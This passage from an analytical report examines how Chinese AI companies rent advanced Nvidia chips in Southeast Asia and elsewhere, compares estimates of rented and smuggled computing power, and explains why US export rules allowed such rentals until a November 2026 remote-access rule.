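In December 2025 TikTok announced that it would invest more than 200 billion reais, roughly $38 billion, in a data center project in the northeastern Brazilian state of Ceará. Like the Thai project, it could house AI chips, but TikTok could also use ordinary servers there for its many Brazilian users. Brazil later came under the same US license requirement as Thailand, so advanced chips for either site would now need US government approval.

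ByteDance's leases with DayOne belong with these cases too, since their reported purposes don't include AI training.

### Alibaba and the question of Singapore

Reports link Alibaba to offshore training but not to a particular cluster. A November 2025 Financial Times article on training in Southeast Asia, republished in The Irish Times, gave no operator or chip count for Alibaba, which develops Qwen, or ByteDance, which develops Doubao. It named DeepSeek as an exception that was training in China.

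Neither Alibaba nor ByteDance responded to the newspaper's questions. The later reports on Aolani give a country, an operator and a number of chips for ByteDance, but there are no equivalent details for Alibaba. Alibaba discussed renting from Nscale, though EconoTimes did not list that among the completed agreements.

The article identified Singapore and Malaysia as the places where Chinese demand had driven the growth of data centers. In these cases, Singapore is often a business address rather than the location of the chips. Aolani and DayOne have their headquarters there, and ByteDance's subsidiary Spring is a Singapore company, although its known chips are in Norway. Export statistics or company registers that point to Singapore can therefore be a poor guide to where a Chinese company does its computing.

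### The Gulf

There is little evidence that Chinese developers train models in the Gulf. The Irish Times reported that Chinese companies were expanding their access to data centers in regions such as the Middle East, but it did not name any companies or sites or say how many chips were involved. Alibaba's cloud division has operated in Dubai for years and opened a second data center there in October 2025. Like the Thai cloud zones, the new data center serves local customers, and its existence doesn't show that Alibaba trains Qwen there.

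Well before the boom in Southeast Asia, US officials feared that Chinese companies could use restricted hardware through partners in the Gulf without bringing any of it into China. Their main concern was G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that held stakes in several Chinese firms, including ByteDance. According to The Decoder, the US government made G42 sell those stakes in 2024 as a condition of continuing to buy Nvidia chips and securing a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft.

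G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had already told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. The promise addressed only part of the concern, since removing Chinese equipment would not by itself stop G42 from renting American chips to Chinese customers.

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and to Humain, a state-backed AI company in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips if it met strict security and reporting requirements. Secretly taking on a Chinese tenant would be very risky for either company, since the US government could refuse its next order. Operators in Malaysia or Indonesia did not face the same pressure before November 2026, because they could buy chips without US approval. This may partly explain why the detailed reports of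 Chinese leases come from Southeast Asia and not from the Gulf.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is at the center of a dispute over whether Nvidia chips sent to Southeast Asia stayed there. Alice Huang founded it in 2023. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Nvidia approved the company within four days and that it later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products.

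US authorities are investigating Megaspeed. They suspect it of helping Chinese customers get access to advanced chips under US export controls, according to *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters article on AsiaOne. That could mean renting out chips in Southeast Asia, as many other operators lawfully did at the time, or smuggling them into China. Megaspeed denies illegally diverting chips to China.

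Reports about Megaspeed's customers are also incomplete. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Alice Huang had business dealings and investment ties with leading Chinese technology companies, including Tencent and Alibaba. Company filings in Singapore show that an Alibaba subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, financed Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company with links to Megaspeed. A large customer might well lend money to a company and also rent its chips, but the financing alone does not show that Alibaba did both. Neither Alibaba nor Tencent immediately responded to Reuters.

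In addition to the export control allegations, The New York Times reported that US authorities had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies this, and Reuters could not verify it.

In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that Blackwell chips were at a data center in Shanghai with ties to Huang and Megaspeed. According to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026), its reporters found them through loan documents. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had borrowed 96 million yuan ($14 million) from a local bank and pledged a GB300 rack as security. The documents gave the rack's serial number, which the reporters looked up in a public warranty database that showed the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte had built the rack.

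A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server at the same site and listed 32 servers with H200 chips when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. Kezhan has a parent company in Tokyo, and its lender belongs to a Shanghai government agency, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

These documents are good evidence that Blackwell hardware was in Shanghai, since a borrower has little reason to invent a valid serial number. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed such racks were too big to smuggle. A GB300 rack is about two meters tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms.

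The loan is puzzlingly large, though. The Aolani plan implies a price of around $5 million per rack, so the bank lent almost three times the value of its collateral. Shuoyao may also have pledged other property, or the rack may be worth far more in China, where nobody can legally buy one without a US license.

The filings do not show that Megaspeed supplied any of this hardware. Gigabyte said on 30 November that the rack was a licensed sample it had shipped to Malaysia in late 2025, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). How the rack got from Malaysia to Shanghai remains unconfirmed. Shuoyao called its ties to Megaspeed "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". Nvidia said that all its transactions complied with the law at the time, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to 中财网's *英伟达Blackwell芯片现身上海关联数据中心* (2026),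 a Chinese financial news item.

The amount of hardware is also small. One rack holds 72 chips, and 32 H200 servers with the usual eight chips each would hold 256. Even if all this hardware had come from Megaspeed, it would be a tiny part of $2 billion in purchases. The rest could still be in Southeast Asia, serving customers remotely, as Megaspeed's business model would suggest. Investigators would have to inspect the data centers or trace serial numbers to confirm this.

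### Smaller developers

ByteDance and Tencent sign leases large enough to attract press coverage or appear in a supplier's accounts. Smaller Chinese developers are harder to trace, and INF Tech is unusual among them because both its name and the cluster it uses are known.

More Chinese companies appear to rent computing power abroad. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release every six months. It expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times. Moonshot must therefore rely heavily on foreign chips for training, wherever they are.

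Demand rose further in November 2026, as Chinese companies began to fear tighter US restrictions. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to reserve Nvidia capacity overseas, and that other companies had contacted data center operators about doing so. Smaller AI developers were considering approaching the large rental companies in Southeast Asia. The article appeared on 12 November, a week before the remote-access rule took effect, so the companies had very little time to sign contracts.

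## How much computing power do Chinese companies rent abroad?

Two estimates from spring 2026 put the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad at about 670,000 and about 1 million H100-equivalents. Even the lower figure is more than seven times the roughly 90,000 that ByteDance's planned cluster with Aolani in Malaysia would supply. The two estimates involve a good deal of guesswork, as both acknowledge.

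### Why nobody outside the industry knows

Cloud companies know who signs their contracts, but they rarely publish the names. The newsletter ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves companies based in China, and none would say. The US government may not have this figure. Cassia King, who wrote one of the two estimates, was not aware of any provider that shared it with the government.

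The US government began looking into the question late, in August 2026, when the enforcement arm of BIS started listing the countries where Chinese companies use Nvidia chips remotely, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). A list of countries doesn't give the number of chips. BIS still did not quantify the computing power involved when it announced its remote-access rule that November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026).

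Nvidia may know more than anyone else about how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, because it needs some information about who its cloud partners' customers are to enforce a limit on Chinese customers. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia asked its cloud partners outside China to keep Chinese customers below a share that has ranged from 30% to 49%. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the latest version of the limit requires at least 51% of customers to be non-Chinese.

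Even a complete customer list could mislead, because some Chinese companies rent through intermediaries or foreign subsidiaries, as Tencent and ByteDance have done. Small customers are even harder to find, because one that rents a few servers for a month is unlikely to appear in a newspaper or a prospectus. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) mentions at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries.

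Estimates also depend on whether they count chips under contract, chips installed, or chips in use. ByteDance's cluster with Aolani, for example, was still mostly a plan when the Journal reported it. Counting planned clusters as finished can make an estimate much too high. But an estimate that includes only finished clusters goes out of date within months, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

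### Owning chips and using them

Better figures exist for the chips that Chinese companies own. At the end of 2025 they had just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That was a little over 1 million H100-equivalents, out of about 20 million worldwide. Google alone had about 5 million.

That 5% is a poor measure of how much computing power Chinese developers can use, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud provider rather than the company renting them. ByteDance could double the number of chips it rents in Malaysia without changing the Chinese share.

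The ownership figure also excludes smuggled chips, and the only Chinese-designed chips it includes are Huawei's. ChinaTalk counted roughly another 200,000 H100-equivalents supplied by other Chinese designers, such as Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an October 2026 analysis of customs records that counts computing power by location instead of ownership. It found that about 10% of the AI computing power added since 2022 had ended up in China, against 72% in the United States. The Chinese figure includes chips made in China, and it may be higher than the ownership figure partly because customs records can reveal smuggled chips. But it still excludes chips that ByteDance rents in Malaysia.

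Only a count by user would include the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI began publishing such a count in the fall of 2026, but so far it covers only five American developers. Epoch hopes to add other leading developers, such as the top Chinese laboratories.

### From 670,000 to 9 million

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to bracket the amount from both sides. The post appeared on 22 May. Its upper bound starts with all the leading American AI chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 and removes those that Chinese customers could not be renting:

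- Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips supplied about 20 million H100-equivalents in total.
- About 16 million remain after subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services.
- About 11 million remain after subtracting the computing power that cloud companies provide to leading US laboratories.
- About 9 million remain after sorting through the smaller buyers that Epoch AI groups together as "Other".

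For the third step, King included data centers that opened as late as May 2026, because new chips take at least three to six months to test and put into service.

The upper bound is all the computing power available for rent, so Chinese companies would reach it only if they were the only customers, which nobody believes. Even that total may be too high, because Google and Microsoft use many of their chips for their own products, such as search, and the total may include some of those chips.

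King based the lower bound of 670,000 on rentals that journalists have reported. This would increase China's computing power by more than 60%, which implies that King estimated the existing amount at about 1.1 million.

The cases for which the press had reported chip counts by then add up to much less than 670,000. ByteDance's plan with Aolani, its talks in Indonesia, Tencent's contracts with Datasection and INF Tech's cluster at Indosat would total about 150,000 H100-equivalents even if every plan succeeded. Most of the remainder probably comes from clusters whose sizes are only estimated. If some of those are smaller than reported or still under construction, the true amount could be below King's lower bound.

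King considers 670,000 the more likely figure if the reports are accurate. The range is so wide because the lower bound includes only known rentals, while the upper bound includes every chip available to rent. Chinese customers would need to rent about 7% of those chips to reach the lower bound. No public data show their actual share.

King also points out that Washington at the time reportedly limited licenses for H200 chips to 75,000 per Chinese customer, but it set no limit on how many H200s, or faster Blackwell chips, the same customer could rent.

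### ChinaTalk's count of the supply

The other estimate of renting is part of a larger attempt to count all the computing power available to China. In the first part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria adds up four sources:

- foreign chips that China bought legally: 460,000 H100-equivalents
- smuggled chips: 452,000
- chips of Chinese design: 904,000
- chips that Chinese companies use remotely: 1,026,000

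The total is about 2.8 million, and Zakaria is 90% confident that it lies between 1.8 million and 4.8 million. A little over a third of the total is rented.

Zakaria estimated the remote part with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, within limits the researcher sets, and records how the results vary. The uncertain quantities were the sizes of Chinese companies' clusters abroad. The most important was a cluster that ByteDance uses with Oracle in Johor, in southern Malaysia. Zakaria also set ranges for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia, and relied on tender documents and other reports for the ranges of data centers in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. INF Tech's cluster had a narrow range because its chip count was known.

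The simulation then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. The estimate rises or falls with this multiplier, which the researcher has to choose without much evidence. Zakaria's range for remote access is 600,000 to 1.8 million, and ChinaTalk calls this part "the mother of all uncertainties". If the other three figures are right, renting supplies between a quarter and half of China's total.

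The biggest gap in Zakaria's information is about neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. He had heard many stories of Chinese customers repeatedly asking neoclouds for capacity, but he had not heard how many neoclouds agreed.

A Chinese government speech, which a reader of the article pointed out, provides a rough check on the part of the total that is inside China. According to the speech, the country's AI computing power had reached 1.59 million petaflops by the end of 2025. A petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations per second. If the figure refers to dense 16-bit operations, it is equal to about 1.6 million H100s, which is fairly close to the total of about 1.8 million for ChinaTalk's three domestic categories. The check does not cover rented chips, which are outside the country.

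Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending signals over long distances. Another reader disagrees, and seems right about training runs inside a single data center, which engineers in China can control by remote login. But the million H100-equivalents are certainly not all in one place, so latency could still limit a run that uses chips at several sites.

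### Working back from demand

In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimates how much computing power China's AI services need and calculates the number of chips from that. He also gets 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The two authors did not compare results until they had finished, so the agreement looks impressive.

Corvino first estimates that running AI models for all their users takes 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. Business customers account for about 50,000 of these. He gets this number by estimating American business use, partly from OpenAI's disclosures, and assuming Chinese use is about 40% as large. He is least sure about the 45,000 for surveillance, military and industrial systems, because there is little public information about them.

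Chips that serve users are often idle, for example at night. Corvino assumes that they are in use 55% of the time, which brings his estimate for serving users to about 431,000 chips. For training, he starts from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. He raises this by half because he suspects underreporting, then estimates how many training runs of various sizes other developers carry out. Training adds 128,000 chips, for a minimum total of about 558,000.

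To get from there to 2.8 million, Corvino assumes that only 20% of the chips China has bought are working at any given moment. The others may be in transit, awaiting installation, in reserve or idle between training runs. A share of 30% would lower the total to 1.9 million, and a share of 10% would raise it to 5.6 million.

This last step seems to count some idle time twice. The minimum of 558,000 already includes chips that sit idle at night or between training runs, and dividing by 20% allows for them again. Corvino's figures imply that about 271,000 H100-equivalents are in use on average, with 237,000 serving users and about 34,000 training models. Dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million, half his published total.

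A single assumption can also make the estimate much higher. One reader asked ChinaTalk about a Chinese government figure of 140 trillion tokens a day. Tokens are the short pieces of text that AI models read and write. In his business estimate, Corvino assumes that an H100 handles 0.8 million tokens an hour. At that speed, processing 140 trillion tokens a day would take 7.3 million H100s running nonstop. This is probably far too many, because chips process users' text much faster than they write answers, and small models need much less computing power per token.

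In principle, subtracting domestic supply from total demand could show how much computing power China rents abroad. ChinaTalk's three domestic categories total 1.8 million H100-equivalents, so a total need of 2.8 million would leave 1 million to come from abroad. But Corvino's range of 1.9 million to 5.6 million for total need would leave between 100,000 and 3.8 million. If the total is 1.4 million, China would need no rented chips, which contradicts the documented leases. Corvino says that both estimates may be wrong in ways that cancel out.

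### What money and electricity suggest

Sales figures suggest that the offshore market is large, but they don't show how much of it is Chinese. Parekh reports that China provided about 7% of Nvidia's revenue in the six months through July 2026. Culper Research, a short seller that profits if Nvidia's share price falls, estimates that Chinese demand, including sales to customers outside China, accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's revenue in the previous fiscal year. That estimate may include smuggled chips as well as rented ones.

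Parekh also cites a former White House official's figure of about $80 billion for AI chip imports by Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand in 2026. At the $43,000 to $69,000 per Blackwell chip that Indosat and Aolani faced, that sum would buy 2.9 million to 4.7 million H100-equivalents. If Chinese customers took 30% to 49% of them, in line with Nvidia's limits, they would have 0.9 million to 2.3 million from that year's imports alone.

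This figure is probably too high for rentals, because American cloud companies also import chips for their own data centers in the region, some shipments may appear in more than one country's statistics, and some chips went on to China. Still, it shows that the spring estimates could already be too low by the end of 2026.

Reported power capacity is also consistent with a large figure. A Blackwell chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including the rest of the server and cooling, so the 838 megawatts that ByteDance has reportedly agreed to rent from DayOne could power about 420,000 of them, equivalent to about 1 million H100s. However, the stated purposes of this capacity don't include AI training, and much of it may not exist yet.

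### Smuggled chips are a separate amount

Smuggled chips don't belong in an estimate of rented computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is almost the same as King's lower bound for renting, but only by coincidence, because Epoch AI did not count chips that Chinese customers use abroad.

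Epoch AI estimated the amount in two ways. It first added up the chips that court cases and press investigations described as missing or diverted from lawful supply chains, and got a total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90% of this came from two cases. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. The other involves Megaspeed, the cloud company in Singapore.

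Epoch AI then lowered the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave 530,000. It assumed that reporters and investigators find about a quarter of all smuggling, but allowed for anywhere from 10% to 80%. The second approach multiplied the number of sellers on China's gray market by the number of chips each sells, which gave about 700,000. Epoch AI averaged the two sets of simulations, with more weight on the first, to get its estimate of 660,000.

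ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 is lower mainly because Epoch AI thinks more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which count for more than H100s.

Megaspeed shows how easily rented and smuggled chips can be confused. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 as possibly smuggled, but is highly uncertain. If they were in a data center that Nvidia didn't visit, Chinese customers might be renting them. The 86,000 chips that Nvidia found would supply about 190,000 H100-equivalents if their mix of models were similar to that of the missing chips. That is twice the size of ByteDance's planned Aolani cluster. It is not publicly known who uses these chips.

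Later evidence suggests more smuggling. Parekh reports that the Journal saw records of Megaspeed arranging to send nearly $12 billion worth of Nvidia chips to companies in China. The records don't show what arrived. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, found diverted chips in just six months of government records and concluded that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

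The largest figure comes from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, where Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) write in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Assuming that figure includes power for servers and cooling, it amounts to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents if the chips are all H100s, or 1.9 million if they are all Blackwells. If it covers only the chips themselves, both numbers double. The figure comes from the firm's private data, so outsiders can't check it.

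SemiAnalysis has published some supporting trade data in *No Red Flags*, where Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) find at least $11 billion worth of suspicious shipments in 2026. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Much of the gap could be innocent, because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it first went. The category also includes ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues therefore rely on prices. The machines that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary servers. They note that the $11 billion excludes chips rented out in Malaysia.

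### The estimates side by side

The amounts below are in H100-equivalents. The rows overlap, so adding them all up would count many chips more than once.

| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Amount | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King, lower bound | Chips that Chinese companies reportedly rent | May 2026 | 670,000 | None given |
| ChinaTalk | Chips that Chinese companies use remotely | Spring 2026 | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
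| King, upper bound | All chips for rent, to anyone | Chips sold through 2025 | 9 million | None given |
| Epoch AI | Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones | End of 2025 | Just over 1 million | None given |
| ChinaTalk | Legal imports and chips of Chinese design | Spring 2026 | 1.36 million | About 1–1.7 million |
| ChinaTalk | Smuggled chips | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
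| Epoch AI | Smuggled chips | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Patel and colleagues | Restricted chips in China, converted from 1.5 gigawatts | November 2026 | 1.1–1.9 million | Twice as high if the power is for chips alone |
| ChinaTalk, supply | Everything China can use, including rented chips | Spring 2026 | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |
| ChinaTalk, demand | Everything China is thought to need | Spring 2026 | 2.8 million | 1.9–5.6 million |

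## Why was renting controlled chips abroad legal until November 2026?

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces, cover the export of goods, software and technology, their re-export from one foreign country to another, and their transfer within a country. A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia receives only the results of its computations. BIS decided in 2009 that selling computing power in this way is not an export.

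### The opinions of 2009 and 2014

The decision came in a letter answering a company's questions about cloud computing. BIS (2009) concluded that the EAR do not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The EAR do apply to any controlled software, or unpublished manuals on how to use the system, that the provider sends the customer. The provider has no duty to ask about the customer's nationality.

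Under the letter, a provider is not the exporter when a customer sends its computing results abroad, because the customer gets the main benefit. By the same reasoning, a cloud operator would not be the exporter of a finished model that its tenant copies to Beijing.

Five years later, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the argument to software. If a foreign customer runs a program on an American server without downloading it, "there is no export of software". This applied even to a foreign government using encryption software that it might have needed a license to receive.

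Neither opinion was about AI chips. The 2009 letter describes customers who share a changing pool of machines and a provider who cannot see what they run, and BIS warned that different facts could lead to different obligations. A cluster of 36,000 chips that an operator installs for ByteDance is a very different arrangement. But the main argument doesn't depend on size or sharing, because a tenant receives no hardware, however many chips it uses.

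Sharing did matter to another part of the letter, about computers exported under a license exception. Such an exception lets exporters ship without an individual license if they meet certain conditions. One condition barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the computers, in person or over a network. BIS applied the ban to individual systems whose users the provider could identify, but not to clouds where it was impossible to tell which user was on which machine.

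So BIS could already restrict remote access in 2009, but only through a condition on exporting the hardware. The November 2026 rule similarly works through the license for the chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule considerably narrows the earlier position but does not entirely overturn it.

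### Buying the chips and renting them

Sales of controlled chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad, unlike rentals, have required a license since 17 November 2023, when BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect. The requirement depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and the rule treats Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo in the same way as China. The law firm Blank Rome, in *Breaking down the Latest National Security Tech Regulations*, describes the requirement as an attempt to stop such companies from setting up their own servers in third countries to train AI models.

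Suppose a Chinese developer wants to use 100 servers, with 800 H100 chips, in a data center in Malaysia. Before 19 November 2026, the need for a license depended on who bought them:

| Arrangement | Did the exporter need a US license? |
|---|---|
| The developer's Malaysian subsidiary buys the servers | Yes, because its ultimate parent is in China |
| A Malaysian-owned operator buys the servers and rents them to the subsidiary | Generally no |
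| A Chinese cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary buys the servers and rents them to a Malaysian bank | Yes, because the buyer's ultimate parent is in China |

In the first two cases, the developer could train the same model on the same machines. The third case follows from Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, which gives Chinese cloud providers abroad as an example of companies the test covers. A Malaysian bank's computing could therefore involve a license when a Chinese developer's did not.

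A tenant that leases only floor space and power, as DayOne's customers do, is in the same position as a subsidiary that buys chips, so the opinions on cloud computing don't help it.

The test can be hard to apply to companies with several owners, such as a joint venture owned equally by a Malaysian group and a Chinese one. Lawyers asked in 2023 whether a company could have more than one "ultimate parent", and BIS has still not answered, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

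### A year of doubt about purchases

In 2025, exporters could reasonably wonder whether the headquarters test still applied to the most powerful chips. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the test for those chips into a new worldwide license requirement, and in May BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule.

Some Chinese companies seem to have acted as if it had. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* cites a South China Morning Post report that Chinese AI firms had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. One source thought the total was probably in the hundreds of thousands. Tom's Hardware refers to both servers and chips, but chips are far more plausible, since even 200,000 eight-chip servers would hold 1.6 million chips. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says only that the number is unclear.

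On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the headquarters test still applied. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the test also applied to servers and other products containing the chips.

The test had also become stricter. The 2023 version applied when the exporter knew the chips were going to a Chinese-owned company. According to Hogan Lovells, after the AI Diffusion Rule moved the test, BIS could act against an exporter that had no such knowledge. An exporter that believed a false statement about a buyer's ownership could therefore be liable.

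Until further notice, BIS let "bona fide" data center operators keep using, storing and servicing chips that had arrived without the necessary license, as long as they otherwise followed the EAR. Operators needed that assurance because the EAR forbid anyone to deal in goods they know were exported unlawfully, but BIS did not define "bona fide". BIS also pointed companies to its procedure for reporting their own violations, which, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, may be a sign that it expected exporters to review past deals.

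The guidance contains nothing about Chinese companies renting chips that someone else had bought. A developer whose subsidiary could no longer buy servers in Malaysia could still rent them there.

### Weapons, military intelligence and license conditions

Some rentals did need a license. According to the 2009 letter, a "US person", which includes American citizens and companies, may need one even for a service that is not an export. This applied if the provider knew that its service would directly assist missile development in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. In the EAR, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a provider cannot protect itself by avoiding obvious questions.

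A policy statement of 13 May 2025 applied this kind of restriction to AI. In what it called an update to its earlier advisory opinions, BIS (2025) listed three activities that might need a license:

- supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train AI models for a company with its headquarters in China
- changing the use or user of chips that a provider already has, so that they train models for such a company
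- any support by a US person for such training

The sentence before the list limits all three items to cases where the party knows that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, so the list is not a general ban on training models for Chinese companies. Training an ordinary shopping assistant for Alibaba would not normally qualify. BIS did say that access to chips for training "has the potential" to enable military uses, but that potential does not make a military use highly probable. The statement also covered only training, so it did not restrict a Chinese company that rented chips to run a finished model.

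The statement's practical effect may have been greater than its legal scope. BIS warned that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, for training models that could support such uses for Chinese parties, even if the company had broken no rule. A Malaysian operator on the list could lose its supply of Nvidia chips. The statement was not a regulation, but it raised the level of checking BIS expected from the industry, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. Using a middleman would not necessarily protect a company. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* interprets training "for or on behalf of" a Chinese party as including indirect arrangements.

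BIS could also restrict remote access through the terms of a license. For example, the January 2026 policy on selling H200-class chips to China requires the buyer to screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026). But a Malaysian-owned operator could buy H100s without a license, so BIS could not use license terms to restrict whom the operator served.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had argued in its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* that to restrict offshore rentals with its existing powers, BIS would have to use its controls on US persons. Those controls could reach Oracle, but they would be much weaker against a foreign operator with no American staff. BIS eventually chose to control the chips instead, which lets it reach foreign operators as well. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress,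 would add remote access to the export control law itself.

### Were some deployments already unlawful?

Nvidia has consistently treated offshore rental as lawful. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports that Nvidia defended ByteDance's Malaysian cluster as something the export rules allow by design, and argued that business with such clouds would bring the United States "tens of billions of dollars and high paying jobs". The article adds that ByteDance was not on the Entity List or the US list of military end users. It describes the 2023 controls as mainly restricting where the hardware goes rather than where people use its computing power. That is broadly right, though the controls also depended on who the buyer's parent company was.

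The November 2026 rule casts doubt on this position. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. If a company relied on the old opinions, BIS could regard its existing business as a violation.

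Suppliers may have needed a license all along to export some of the chips that Chinese companies rented, depending on what "for" means in the May 2026 guidance. The guidance begins by requiring a license to export chips "to" companies with Chinese headquarters, but later refers to chips that are "for" them. It also says that BIS's promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement covers only chips that are not for such companies. If an operator orders thousands of chips because ByteDance has agreed to rent them, one could argue that they are for ByteDance, even though the operator owns them.

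A lease begins to resemble a purchase if the tenant pays for most of the hardware in advance and has the sole right to use it for its working life. Tom's Hardware noted that it was not completely clear who was funding the ByteDance cluster in Malaysia, and that initial payments had reportedly been made. Prepayment doesn't by itself transfer ownership, though, and Aolani has said that its customers have no claim over its chips.

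A second argument is about transfers within a country, which the 2025 policy statement defines as a change in end use or end user. When an operator moves chips from a Malaysian customer to a Chinese one, different people use them. If that counts as a transfer, the headquarters test could apply long after the chips have left the factory.

BIS's own statements make both arguments hard to sustain for ordinary rentals. Its 2025 policy statement covered both chips supplied to a cloud provider and chips the provider already had, and said that a license might be needed if the party knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use. That limit would have made little sense if every large rental to a Chinese company had already needed a license under the headquarters test. The 2026 rule also describes its restrictions on overseas data centers as new. In its press release, BIS (2026) said the aim was to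 keep companies from using remote computing to circumvent existing restrictions, which suggests that those restrictions had not covered it. Wiley's lawyers also conclude that before the rule, US controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where sending the chips would have required a license.

The industry therefore has the better case on a standard rental, where an operator buys chips for its general business and a Chinese company is one of several customers. The case is weaker if the operator bought the chips for one Chinese tenant, and weaker still if the tenant paid for them. It fails if the operator knew that the tenant was training a model for Chinese military intelligence. Most contracts are private, so outsiders can rarely tell which of these situations applies to a particular cluster.

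The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations until November 2026, although BIS did not enforce it. Shortly before the May 2026 guidance, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that BIS had not completed the notifications it needed to put its non-enforcement policy into effect. Baker McKenzie thinks the finding changed nothing for exporters in practice, but it means some operators received their chips under a promise of non-enforcement rather than a settled rule.

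If BIS did treat an earlier deployment as unlawful, companies other than the original exporter could also be breaking the rules, including any that knowingly serviced the chips or bought them secondhand. The May 2026 assurance might not help, because BIS gave it in connection with the headquarters guidance and can withdraw it at any time.

Operators already serving large Chinese customers have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to get a license if they want to continue. Those who don't "face future export restrictions", which seems to refer to limits on their future chip purchases rather than fines for past rentals. But an operator that applies will presumably have to describe its existing arrangement to BIS, which may consider it a violation.

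## What would the AI Diffusion Rule have changed, and why was it dropped?

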